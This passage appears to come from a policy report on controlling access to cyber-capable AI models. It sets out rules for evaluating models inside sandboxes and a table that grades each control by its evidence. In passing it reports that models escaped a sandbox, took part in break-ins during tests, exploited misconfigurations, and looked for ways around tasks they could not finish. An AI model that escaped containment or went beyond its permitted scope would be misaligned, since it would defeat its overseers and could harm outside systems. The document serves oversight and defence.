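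The 90 minutes have to include the time it takes to notice the leak. In the contractors' case, responding instantly to the outside tip would have cut the exposure by less than half a percent. Revoking access faster does almost nothing to limit leaks of this kind unless the developer also detects them sooner.

Revocation can take several minutes. OpenAI tells administrators to allow up to about 15 minutes for changes to an API project and about 10 for a ChatGPT workspace, and turning access off probably takes about as long as turning it on. Mistaken revocations are another problem because they lock out defenders, as OpenAI's faulty verification did in August. A developer that revokes access quickly should therefore also be able to restore it quickly.

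### Anthropic's rules for partners that test without cyber safeguards

After the break-ins of summer 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These practices deal more with harm caused by approved tests than with leaks to outsiders.

- The test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that by default can reach only the model's own API. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, where the model cannot take them. The partner verifies this setup before every evaluation.
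- Before testing begins, the partner has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. The model must stop and report if it succeeds.
- The partner confirms that each task is solvable, because models that cannot finish a task often look for a way around it.
- The prompt states the permitted targets and actions as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, but "You do not have internet access" is not, since the second sentence may turn out to be false.
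- A live monitor that knows the permitted scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Each practice addresses a failure in the earlier incidents. In Irregular's environment, for example, the prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access. Checking the connection before the run would very likely have prevented those break-ins. The rules do not depend on the sandbox alone, since a sandbox can have unknown flaws like the one OpenAI's models escaped through in July.

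Anthropic's recent internal evaluations offer some support. A search of them found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Both findings came from automated monitors, which could have missed something.

The rules slow down evaluations. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models until the practices were in place, and partners must now test each environment before they can test a model. If an evaluation needs the internet, the partner must separately discuss with Anthropic whether it can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits. Anthropic has asked partners to commit to the rules but has not described an audit.

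The largest gap is that the August rules do not cover customers who use Mythos for ordinary defensive work. OpenAI gives Daybreak customers similar advice about sandboxes, scope and monitoring, but presents it as best practice.

### Grading the controls

In the table, "tested by experiment" means researchers, a government or a developer measured the control or a close equivalent. "Observed in use" means a developer already uses the control, which shows that it is workable but not that it prevents leaks. "Borrowed by analogy" means the argument for the control comes from other fields.

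| Control | Main effect | Grade | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID and selfie checks | Fewer false applicants | Tested by experiment | Government tests with widely varying error rates |
| Organisation checks | Fewer front companies | Borrowed by analogy | Shell companies helped deceive over 100 employers |
| Limits on user numbers | Fewer leaks | Observed in use | Anthropic's caps of 25 and 75 users; effect not measured |
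| Expiring accounts | Fewer leaks | Borrowed by analogy | Practice in other industries |
| Safeguards lifted only as needed | Less for an intruder to use | Tested by experiment | 2.0% of advanced requests completed with Blue, 95.0% with Red |
| Phishing-resistant login | Fewer stolen logins | Tested by experiment | Strong results outside AI |
| Approved networks | Stolen keys fail elsewhere | Observed in use | Default for GPT-6 Cyber; no published results |
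| Bans on resale and third-party use | Fewer unvetted users | Observed in use | Rules published, compliance unknown |
| 30-day retention | Faster detection, clearer record | Observed in use | Anthropic caught some thefts by comparing requests over time |
| Live monitoring | Shorter leaks, less harm | Tested by experiment | Three past incidents, all caught |
| Insider-threat programmes | Earlier warning | Borrowed by analogy | Mixed record at US agencies |
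| Two-person approval | Fewer thefts by powerful insiders | Observed in use | Anthropic requires it for access to weights |
| Marked or planted content | Finds the source | Tested by experiment | Canary tokens exposed three breaches |
| Rapid revocation | Shorter leaks | Observed in use | 90 minutes from tip to containment |
| Anthropic's August partner rules | Less harm from approved tests | Observed in use | External evaluations resumed under them; no published results |
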